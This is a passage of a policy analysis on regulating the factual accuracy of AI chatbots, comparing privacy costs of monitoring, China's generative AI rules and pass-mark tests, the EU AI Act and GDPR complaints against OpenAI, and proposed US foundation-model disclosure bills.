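### Who sees the conversations, and who can't

A probe can run on the same computers as the model and store only a score, so it doesn't have to expose a conversation to anyone new. Checking claims on the web is less private. If someone asks whether their HIV medicine is safe with another drug, the checker may send the names of both drugs to a search company. A lawyer's question about a client could leak in the same way. Providers could keep their own copy of reference works or remove names from searches, though a vaguer search may find the wrong page.

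Investigating errors also creates a privacy risk, because somebody has to read the flagged text. With a detector like the one in the example, most of that text would be true statements from conversations with users who had no reason to expect a reviewer. If a regulator could demand the conversations, the state would gain access to what people ask about their health, politics and legal troubles. A rule could reduce this risk by requiring providers to report only totals, delete the text after a short period, and limit human review to a small sample from users who have agreed to it. But volunteers may ask different questions from everyone else, and people with sensitive questions are probably the least likely to volunteer.

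Leaving monitoring to deployers can protect privacy. A hospital, for example, can check a summary against its own patient notes without sending either to the provider. But a small clinic may not have the staff or money to run a detector, and a provider that never sees the results can't use them to improve its model.

Open-weight providers cannot monitor copies of their models that people download and run on their own computers, because the providers receive neither the questions nor the answers. This limits which providers a law on monitoring can sensibly cover.

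The provider of an open-weight model could still test it before release and publish a probe along with the weights. Obeso and colleagues built their probes for such models and released their training data. But whoever runs the model can switch the probe off, or retrain the model in ways that make the probe less accurate. Any duty to monitor the model in use would have to fall on whoever runs it, which may be the user if the model is a chatbot on a home laptop.

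## China's accuracy rules and pre-launch tests

Testing a model before release is easier to require than monitoring every copy in use, and China already requires it. Since August 2023, every company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had a legal duty to work on its accuracy. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include almost any general chatbot, must also go through a safety assessment with numeric pass marks. China's rules are therefore the closest existing example of a common standard for all providers, although the tests hardly measure factual accuracy. The rules use "provider" more broadly than usual, to include deployers who build a public service on someone else's model.

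### From a result to an effort

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the rules in April 2023. Its main requirement was that generated content "shall be true and accurate", as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The final rules took effect four months later. They require "effective measures" to increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

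The draft set a performance standard that allowed no errors, which the final version replaced with a process standard. If a chatbot gave the wrong birthday for a minor poet, that answer alone would have broken the draft rule. Under the final version, the regulator has to ask what the company did to prevent such errors, and a company that did enough has complied despite the wrong answer. This distinction also matters in lawsuits, such as one the Hangzhou Internet Court decided over a chatbot's false answer.

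Probably no company could have complied with the draft, because even the best models still make some errors. If every company breaks a rule, the regulator can choose which ones to punish.

Other provisions changed in the same direction:

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate |
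| Banned falsehoods | "False information" | "Fake and harmful information" |
| After a bad answer | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct illegal content, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) | None, but regulators can issue warnings or suspend the service |

The wrong birthday is false but hardly harmful, so the final ban doesn't cover it. The duty to retrain doesn't either, since it now applies only to illegal content. If a user complains about the date, the company must handle the complaint and reply, but it doesn't have to change the model.

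The final rules also exempt companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. PwC (2023) attributed the revisions partly to feedback on the draft and saw them as supporting innovation. The rules do not define "effective measures", so a company could do very little and still claim to comply.

### The pass marks

Two technical documents make the rules more specific. A national committee on cybersecurity standards released the first, TC260-003, in February 2024. The second, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is a recommended national standard, as the letters GB/T indicate, but its stated purpose includes supporting the official filing process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated both documents, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and *Cybersecurity Technology*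 (2026).

Both documents use the same three sets of questions:

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

People mark one sample of answers to the content questions, and software marks another by searching for keywords or using a classifier. The model needs 90% on both. Companies should update all the questions at least monthly. They also have to check their training data. At least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items checked by hand must be acceptable, and at least 98% of a larger sample checked by software. Only the 90% is one of the national standard's main requirements, out of the three pass marks in the table. The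 limits on refusals are in an appendix of reference methods.

The third test addresses a problem that the proposal by Evans and colleagues left unsolved. A general chatbot that refused every question would pass the first two tests but fail the third. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as health and gender, so a company can't pass by blocking every question that mentions politics. A test of factual accuracy could also include questions that the model must answer. But the Chinese test checks only whether the model answers, so a wrong answer counts as much as a right one.

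### Where factual errors appear in the tests

Eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values," nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harms to individuals such as defamation. The last two apply to services with special safety needs, such as those that provide medical or financial information.

False statements appear twice on this list. "False and harmful information" counts as a violation of socialist core values, alongside inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. "Inaccurate content" counts as a risk for special services only if it is "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". An ordinary mistake by a homework chatbot fits neither description.

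Even a medical chatbot could pass the test while doing terribly on the accuracy questions. The bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on false and harmful information and 20 on inaccurate content. If a company writes no more than that, a sample of 1,000 will contain at most 70 of them, and the pass mark allows 100 bad answers. The chatbot could fail all 70 and still pass, as long as it gave no more than 30 bad answers to the other questions. A separate pass mark for accuracy would close this gap.

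The national standard has a separate requirement on accuracy, but unlike the content safety requirement, it sets no numerical threshold. Companies must use "technical measures" to reduce errors and bring answers closer to scientific knowledge and mainstream perception. The assessor checks this by reading the company's technical documents, so the requirement covers the company's process for improving accuracy rather than the model's performance.

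The rules on labelling training data show a similar priority. If a spot check finds inaccurate labels in a batch, the company has to redo them, but if the check finds illegal or "unhealthy" content, the company has to discard the whole batch.

"Mainstream perception" is also a poor test of truth, because the mainstream is sometimes wrong, as the early dispute over airborne COVID-19 showed.

### How companies file

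A company can assess its own service or hire someone else to do it. Under TC260-003, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign an in-house report. The report covers each requirement separately. A company that does not meet a requirement can show that another measure works equally well, or describe how it plans to comply.

The company submits the report when it files the service with the authorities. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual filing" system, in which the company sends the central regulator a filing on the algorithm and the provincial office a filing on the generative AI service. Apps that only call a model already on file need a local registration instead. This sensibly avoids testing the same model hundreds of times, though an app can add its own errors, for example by giving the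 model outdated documents.

The system has grown quickly. Cui (2025) reported 64 filed services by December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reported 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps and functions by 31 October 2026. A government can therefore run a scheme with numeric tests for over a thousand services.

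The notice gives the number of services that have filed but not their scores. Apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so a customer can check that two chatbots are on file but can't tell which one is wrong more often. Publishing the scores wouldn't help much, because each company writes its own questions and a score of 95% could mean that the questions were easy.

### What regulators punish

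The published penalties are mostly for missing assessments, missing labels and banned content. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) lists ten typical enforcement cases from September. Two are about AI services, and neither concerns a wrong answer. A company in Sichuan offered a chatbot and image generator without labelling the output as AI-made or meeting the assessment rules, and regulators ordered it offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several other companies' models, also without an assessment. Regulators warned it and ordered it to put this right.

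A national campaign against AI misuse began in April 2026. Its first phase targeted unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. Authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The campaign then turned to false information, violent content, impersonation and harm to children. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that authorities had removed over 5.6 million pieces of content by September. The campaign's stated target was people who use AI to fabricate and spread falsehoods, which is a different problem from unintended factual errors by chatbots. The regulator credited ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and other chatbots with stricter review of training data and output, but the report gives no error rates.

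Other changes in 2026 have done little for accuracy. Separate rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction took effect in July, according to a law firm's Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). That month, the regulator also consulted on a redraft of its general rules for internet services. The new section on AI covers labelling, recommendation algorithms and serious safety risks, according to a summary in Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). The redraft would also require internet services to meet mandatory national standards, but GB/T 45654 is only recommended. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that China's planning agency wants to speed up work on a general AI law. Such a law could give accuracy more weight.

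### The case for the Chinese system

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), law scholars at Renmin University in Beijing, describe China's approach in *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对* as a middle road between light regulation in the United States and strict regulation in the European Union. The rules give this view some support. They require effort rather than perfection, exempt research and let companies substitute equally effective measures. They also set numeric standards where possible, whereas the EU's AI Act contains no numeric pass mark for accuracy.

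The number of filed services has grown almost twentyfold in under three years, so the tests have not generally kept companies out. They may still have kept out some small ones, since the published totals don't include companies that gave up or never applied. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek all helped to draft the national standard. Their involvement probably made the tests more practical and may also have made them easier to pass.

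CSET doubts that the standard's stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models often. The standard requires a new in-house assessment after each important update, which gives a company that updates its model every few weeks a strong incentive to treat most updates as unimportant.

### Accuracy and censorship in one test

The main political objection is that a company that needs a higher score will gain far more from making its chatbot politically safe than from making it accurate. CSET notes that many of the listed risks, such as bias and copyright infringement, are widely recognised abroad, while others are specific to China's censored internet. One pass mark covers all of them, and at least 400 of the 2,000 content questions must concern socialist core values, compared with 20 on gross inaccuracy.

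The two aims can also conflict. An accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 could fail the test because it harms "the national image", a listed risk, while a false but flattering one might pass. Evans and colleagues feared that a government would take control of the bodies that judge truth. China's government didn't need to, because the same regulator was responsible for both accuracy and political content from the start.

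Another country could copy China's testing method without the political questions. Question banks, random samples, pass marks and limits on refusals work just as well for questions about drug doses or court cases. But a government that can keep a chatbot off the market for failing a test may be tempted to add political questions later. A law could guard against this by limiting the test to questions with clear answers and letting companies challenge the questions in court.

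### Have factual errors fallen?

The public record doesn't show whether the rules have made Chinese chatbots more accurate. Models have improved everywhere since 2023, so a fall in errors alone wouldn't show that the rules worked.

Weak evidence suggests that the rules have not brought providers to a common level of reliability. On the original version of AA-Omniscience, an independent test, DeepSeek V4 Pro was far more likely than GLM-5.2 to guess when it lacked the answer, although both come from Chinese companies subject to the same rules. The evidence is weak because the questions were in English and the versions tested may differ from the chatbots on file.

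The regulator could learn more by asking every filed service the same factual questions each year and publishing the results. It already has a list of the services, and according to AGORA's text, the rules require providers to give inspectors technical support and data.

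## Accuracy in European Union law

China requires every public generative AI service to work on its accuracy. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires accuracy only of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of general-purpose models mostly have to document their work, and the Act does not specify how accurate their models must be. Data protection law fills a small part of this gap by requiring companies to keep the personal data they handle accurate. Complaints on that basis have so far moved slowly.

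### High-risk systems

An AI system is high-risk if it could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives credit assessment, recruitment, education and critical infrastructure as examples. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the Act requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life. The company must declare that level, and the measure it used, in the instructions for use. The Commission, the EU's executive, must work with bodies that specialise in measurement to encourage the development of benchmarks.

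A company that sells software for marking school essays might test how often the software's mark falls within one point of a teacher's, find that this happens 92% of the time, and print the figure in the instructions. Article 15 combines a disclosure rule with a performance standard, but the standard contains no number, so it does not settle whether 92% is enough. The disclosure rule is more useful than the standard, although a school would struggle to compare two products if a rival company chose a different measure.

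Article 15 also requires robustness, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets as resilience against disruptions to performance. For a language model, that might include giving the same answer when someone rewords the question. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the Act defines robustness too loosely to give companies much concrete direction. They blame its "horizontal" approach, in which one general duty covers every kind of system and technical standards supply the detail. The same criticism applies to the Act's accuracy requirement.

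Under the Act, the company that markets a high-risk system, referred to here as a deployer, is the system's provider, even if the system runs on someone else's model. A recruitment agency that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants can therefore take on the duties of Article 15, while the company that developed the model does not.

### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under *Article 53*, as reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and on the results of its evaluation, and show it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless their models are among the most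 powerful.

The Act does not name any test of factual accuracy that the documentation must include. A provider that has measured its model's hallucination rate should record the result, but the Act does not clearly require other providers to measure theirs. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, the required contents depend on the model's size and risk profile. *Article 53* makes the documentation confidential, so buyers cannot use it to compare models.

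Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate those models, reduce risks of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. Ordinary factual errors would rarely qualify as a systemic risk, even if a model repeated them to millions of people.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and singles out four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to false statements, but it concerns efforts to distort what people believe or do, which doesn't include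 a chatbot giving someone the wrong date for a battle. The Code sets no maximum error rate and requires no common factual test.

The Code is also voluntary. Providers can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, but following it doesn't shift the burden of proof to regulators.

### The dates that now apply

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It did so mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules.

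| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties on providers of general-purpose models, which don't include an accuracy requirement, already apply to new models. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The accuracy requirement for high-risk systems won't apply for at least another year.

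Even then, a high-risk system already on the market will be exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies a reason to describe an update as minor, as does China's requirement to reassess a model after each important update.

### How Europe writes a standard

The delay matters because the standards are supposed to explain what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes most of the procedure:

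1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. Commission officials attend meetings but don't write the text.
3. National standards bodies put the draft out for public comment, known as an enquiry, and vote on it.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

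The Commission made its request in May 2023, before the Act had passed. The request covers ten subjects, and StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, lists accuracy sixth and robustness seventh. JTC 21 planned to cover both in one document, the draft prEN 18229-2.

By October 2025, work on the standards was so late that CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. They set up a small group to finish the six most delayed drafts and decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its enquiry went well. Comments from such an enquiry would not be addressed until the next edition, so a standard could take effect with known faults.

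The accuracy draft seemed close to its enquiry in early 2026. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the working group had reviewed the last objections and was about to send the text to the Commission. But in July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list, listed prEN 18229-2 with a new subject, transparency. None of the parts it listed covered accuracy, and neither did any of the drafts that Danish Standards listed as in public consultation that month.

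Part 4 now covers accuracy. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, shows that the project for prEN 18229-4 began on 4 August 2026 but gives no date for an enquiry. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the planned document will set out terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector. The old number can still mislead people, because a second DIN entry lists a draft of Part 2, dated January 2027, under the title "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract is about transparency.

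More than three and a half years after the request, Europe has no finished accuracy standard and apparently no public draft of one. The quality management standard gives a rough idea of how long the rest might take. It failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments, but CEN and CENELEC still published it about nine months after its enquiry began. At that pace, the accuracy draft would have to enter its enquiry by about March 2027 to appear before the December deadline. The Commission would then need time to check it.

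Outsiders can't easily follow the work, because drafts are confidential until the enquiry stage. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman announced an investigation into how the Commission ensures that the process is open and inclusive (*Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025), after a civil society group complained about how little the standards bodies have to disclose.

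### Why such a standard fits a general-purpose model badly

If a company follows a standard listed in the Official Journal, the law presumes that its system meets the requirement that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). An authority that thinks the system breaks the law then has to prove it. Companies may show compliance in other ways, but many will probably follow the standard to get the presumption.

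The content of the standard therefore matters a lot. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024, the JRC, the Commission's research centre, accepted that a standard may not be able to set accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted the standard to set out how a company should choose them, test against them and document the evidence. Such a standard would mostly govern the company's process. The maker of the essay software would have to justify its one-point margin and its threshold, perhaps by checking how much two teachers differ when marking the same essay.

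That works because the software has an intended purpose. The general-purpose model inside it might also write code, summarise contracts and answer questions about medicine. These uses need different levels of accuracy, so no single figure would suit them all. Worse, a presumption of conformity for the whole model would give its provider legal protection for uses that nobody had tested.

The Commission's request doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose providers, but the JRC wants the standards to work for high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model. This could be difficult in practice. If the provider replaces the model in June, the essay company's March figure of 92% may no longer be right. The company would have to test again, and it might not be able to correct a new fault in a model it doesn't control.

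None of this rules out common methods of measurement. ETUC's newsletter describes a separate international draft, ISO/IEC 23282, which covers numerical measures for evaluating language systems and explains how to choose, apply and interpret them. A method like this could make two providers' results comparable without setting a minimum score.

### The right to accurate personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies regardless of a model's intended purpose. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct wrong data. People can ask a company to erase or correct wrong data about them and complain to a regulator if it refuses, without proving that they have lost money.

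noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has used this principle against OpenAI at least twice. Its first complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure who turned out to be the group's founder, Max Schrems, according to Fortune (2024). ChatGPT repeatedly gave him a wrong date of birth. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying that correction was not possible. noyb also complained that the company would not disclose what data it held about him or where the data came from.

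In the second, far more serious case, a Norwegian user, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. In its complaint to the Norwegian regulator, noyb (2025) wrote that OpenAI had sent Holmen a template reply. It also argued that OpenAI's warning that "output may not always be accurate" amounted to an admission that the model could not comply with the GDPR. According to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, noyb wanted the regulator to penalise OpenAI and order it to delete the statement and adjust the model to prevent similar errors.

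OpenAI's claim that it could not correct a date of birth is partly convincing, because a model does not store birthdays in a table where an engineer can change one entry. But a company can make its product decline to answer, or look people up instead of guessing. noyb acknowledged that a newer version of ChatGPT, which could search the web, might be less likely to repeat the accusation against Holmen. A disclaimer helps Holmen much less, because a reader who sees it still can't tell which part of the answer is false.

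noyb's demands go further than this. An order to eliminate inaccurate results altogether would resemble China's first draft, which no company could have met. The GDPR's own wording, "every reasonable step", suggests a more workable duty. A regulator could require a chatbot to decline questions about private individuals unless it finds a source, and to block a specific false accusation once someone reports it. Blocking a person's name entirely would be simpler, but it would also suppress true statements, which would be hard to justify for a politician.

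Neither complaint appears to have produced a ruling. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken over the Norwegian case. noyb lists it as pending after a year and eight months, and the last recorded update is from June 2025. ChatGPT has changed several times since then, so any decision will concern an earlier version of the product.

Even a victory for noyb would address only some factual errors. The GDPR protects data about living people, so it doesn't cover a wrong drug dose or an invented court case unless the answer concerns an identifiable person. People also have to find out what a chatbot wrote about them before they can complain. A ruling on one man's date of birth would not show how often the model gets other people's birth dates wrong.

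### Should the accuracy duty cover every model?

The Commission can make a reasonable case for lighter rules. The JRC notes that most AI systems pose little or no risk, so it makes sense to regulate the uses where errors do serious harm. The European Commission's separate *General FAQ* on general-purpose models explains that the Act balances innovation and regulation, and therefore does not treat every company that adjusts a model as the provider of a new one. If it did, a broad accuracy duty could apply to thousands of small firms.

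The EU's experience with another broad duty supports this caution. The Act originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI. The 2026 amendments weakened this, requiring them only to help staff learn about AI, partly because the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones.

However, the focus on intended purpose leaves a gap. A tool for calculating drug doses that is sold as a medical device will probably have to meet Article 15, but a general chatbot that answers the same question will not, because its provider never sold it for that purpose. Yet the Which? survey found that many people rely on AI for medical matters. The 2026 amendments did not add the general duty of truthful output that Wachter and colleagues had found missing from the Act.

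Leaving accuracy to deployers also wastes effort. If a thousand companies build on one model, each has to discover the model's weak subjects itself or trust what the provider chooses to reveal. The provider could run a factual test once and share the results with all of them. They would still need to test their own products, but they would know which subjects to check most closely.

The strongest practical argument for waiting is that experts are unlikely to agree soon on a pass mark for models without a defined purpose if they can't agree in three and a half years on how to judge accuracy for systems that have one. But this is a much weaker objection to publishing results. Article 15's requirement to declare a measure and a score could apply to general-purpose models too, provided a regulator chose the tests.

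The EU already has many of the powers it would need to enforce such a rule. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which should include the best-known chatbots. It can order a company to give it access to such a system, and it can appoint outside auditors and impose daily penalties for obstruction. It can use these powers only to enforce existing duties.

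The Commission might be able to take a first step without a new law. *Article 53* lets it specify how providers measure what they document, so that regulators can compare and verify the figures. The provision specifically mentions computing power and energy use, but its wording does not clearly exclude test results. If the Commission did this for accuracy tests, the AI Office could compare providers' factual accuracy on the same questions. Buyers could not make that comparison unless legislators also changed the confidentiality rule.

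## The US disclosure bill and the choice of which providers to cover

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make public some of the test results that European law keeps confidential. The first version, which Representative Don Beyer introduced in December 2023, could have applied to companies with as few as 30,000 users. His March 2026 version raises that threshold to ten million.

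### What companies would publish

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, a year to write detailed rules. Companies would have to describe their training data, the computing power they used, and each model's purposes and known limitations. They would also have to report how the model performed on "public or industry standard benchmarks", using either their own tests or an audit. The information would appear on the company's website and, in machine-readable form, on a central FTC site. The sponsors argue in *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the public generally can't find out how companies train and test these models.

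The bill also deals with inaccurate answers, but only loosely. It lists twelve sensitive fields, including medicine, elections, education and hiring, and calls for a description of a model's "precautions" where the risk of inaccurate or harmful information is higher. A company could reply that its model tells people to see a doctor, without revealing how often its medical answers are wrong. If the model refuses to answer questions about elections, the company doesn't have to describe any precautions for them.

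The bill also does not name a test, so a company could choose one that makes its model look good. The FTC could prevent this by naming a few tests in its rules, since the bill directs it to improve the transparency of testing.

The standards agency NIST would advise on the rules and their annual updates, and help write a template for small businesses. Its draft guidance on running benchmarks would be a sensible starting point for a common method. But the bill does not require either agency to test models itself.

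A company that broke the rules would face the FTC's existing penalties for unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the bill creates no new penalties. The bill also sets no minimum score, so a company whose model performed very badly could comply by publishing its results.

### From 30,000 users to ten million

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) gave the FTC more discretion over what to require, but its thresholds for use were far lower:

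| | 2023 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Listed information, including test results | FTC must consider requiring it | FTC must require it |
| Sensitive fields | 10 | 12 |
| Models covered | Those that could perform well at dangerous tasks and have over 30,000 users or 100,000 outputs a month | Those that meet any one of four tests: ability at risky tasks, over 10 million monthly users, over 10 million monthly downloads, or training with over 10²⁶ computing operations |
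| Open-source models | FTC must consider separate rules | Exempt if "fully open-source" |
| Small businesses | No special help | Guidance and a three-month grace period |
| FTC funding | $10 million in the first year, then $3 million a year | None specified |

Under the 2023 bill, a start-up with 1,200 users who each requested three answers a day would have passed the output threshold, but the bill applied only to models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The 2026 bill covers models that meet any one of four conditions. One of these is similar to the 2023 risk condition but also includes risks to consumer protection and civil rights. A model with few users could therefore be covered, and its provider might struggle to tell whether it was.

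The FTC could adjust the numerical thresholds later. Apparently through a drafting error, the provision allowing this still refers to a threshold for monthly outputs, which the 2026 bill no longer contains.

The user threshold also counts everyone who uses a model through other companies. Read literally, it would cover a dental practice whose booking chatbot runs on a model with ten million users, because the practice provides "services from" that model. The practice would have lighter duties than the original provider, since it would only have to link to that provider's disclosures and report any significant changes of its own. The bill offers help to small businesses, which suggests that its sponsors expected to cover some of them.

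According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), the trade group TechNet supports federal transparency rules, and companies have asked for one national standard instead of several state ones. But Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, thinks companies may be wary of letting the agency write the rules when critics accuse it of politicisation. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, thinks the bill would encourage lawsuits more than transparency.

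In late August, LegiScan's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the bill since it went to a House committee the day it was introduced. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, as the 2023 version did.

Two of the disclosure bill's sponsors, Beyer and Sara Jacobs, have since joined Celeste Maloy in proposing the broader SAFE AI Act. It would require companies building the most advanced models to produce safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A rival House draft, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, also targets large developers and concerns "catastrophic" risks. A wrong drug dose given to one patient is unlikely to count as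 catastrophic, so neither proposal looks like a substitute for the disclosure bill's provisions on inaccurate answers.

The Senate has its own disclosure bill, which Targeted News Service identifies as the AI Systems Transparency Act. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC would enforce it against "certain AI companies". *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation* (Walter, 2026) reports that these companies would have to disclose information about user data, safeguards and risks.

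### The case for covering everyone

In a letter quoted by the Office of Sen. Britt, the four sponsors of the Senate bill called companies' published reports on their models "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels". Labels help shoppers compare products only if all the products carry them. A clinic choosing between a leading model and a small medical one could not compare their error rates if only the leading model's provider had to publish a report.

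A small provider with a reliable model could publish its results voluntarily, and buyers might then suspect those that didn't, but Erlei and colleagues observed that sellers tend to publish favourable results and leave out the rest. An exemption also rewards companies for not testing their models. A covered provider that finds that 8% of its model's answers about drugs are wrong has to disclose this, while an exempt rival can skip the test and advertise its model as dependable.

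Users of small models may need the information most. Smaller models tended to be less accurate on AA-Omniscience, and people often don't know which model an app uses.

The number of users is also a poor guide to the number of false answers. Suppose each user asks ten questions a month. A model with 20 million users that errs 2% of the time gives four million false answers a month. A model with nine million users that errs 10% of the time gives nine million, yet it falls below the bill's user threshold.

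A company might also stay below the threshold by dividing its users among several models, because the bill counts users per model. Five models with eight million users each would all fall short, although the most powerful would probably meet the test for computing power.

### The case for exempting small providers

However, many providers are far smaller. A model with 20,000 users and the same 10% error rate gives only 20,000 false answers a month. A regulator would have to supervise 200 such models to cover as many errors as the model with 20 million users makes.

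Testing costs about the same however many customers a company has. By the earlier estimate, having people grade news answers every quarter would cost €120,000 to €360,000 a year. The midpoint, €240,000, is about one cent per user for the model with 20 million users and €12 per user for the one with 20,000. A free service could easily close rather than pay that. Small companies also find it harder to afford lawyers, so a vague threshold or a risk of lawsuits is worse for them.

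The argument is much weaker when the requirement is a short test of factual recall. The questions already exist and software can mark the answers, so the test should cost little compared with developing a model. The argument therefore supports requiring less from small providers, but not exempting them altogether. A law could require one cheap test from every provider and expensive audits only for the most widely used products.

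A public body could also run the cheap test itself, which would spare small providers most of the cost and stop companies from choosing their own tests. Artificial Analysis already tests models as small as LFM3-1.7B, though no law requires it. The FTC would need money for this, and the 2026 bill provides none. The $3 million a year in the 2023 bill would probably have paid for a lot of automated testing but few audits by human experts.

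### Open-weight models

The 2026 bill exempts "fully open-source" models however many people use them, but doesn't define the term. It is unclear whether a model would qualify if its provider published the weights but kept the training data secret. The threshold of ten million downloads suggests that the sponsors did not mean to exempt every downloadable model, since the threshold would then have almost no purpose.

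The best argument for the exemption is that outsiders can examine an open model. That makes sense for training data if the provider has published it. It makes less sense for error rates, because outsiders can also test closed models by sending them questions over the internet. Even with an open model, a buyer can't know how often it is wrong unless somebody tests it.

Some open-weight providers are universities or volunteers who earn nothing from their models. The bill covers non-profit organisations, so without an exemption the makers of a popular free model could have the same duties as a large company. Although they can't monitor copies that other people run, they can test the version they release. The EU's partial exemption for open-source providers is a compromise.

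### Regulating the product instead of the model

A different view is that the law should apply to the finished product, because a model's error rate depends heavily on how a company sets it up. The models that Suzgun and colleagues tested got at least 39% of news questions wrong without web search and at most 11% wrong with it. News is an extreme case, since a model can't have learned today's events in training. The gap would probably be much smaller for older facts.

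Reasoning time and instructions can also change the results. A provider could publish an excellent score with search on while a bank uses the same model with search off, giving its customers a much less reliable product than the score suggests. Under the 2026 bill, the bank would have to report any "significant change, retraining, or adaptation", but switching off search or writing new instructions might not count.

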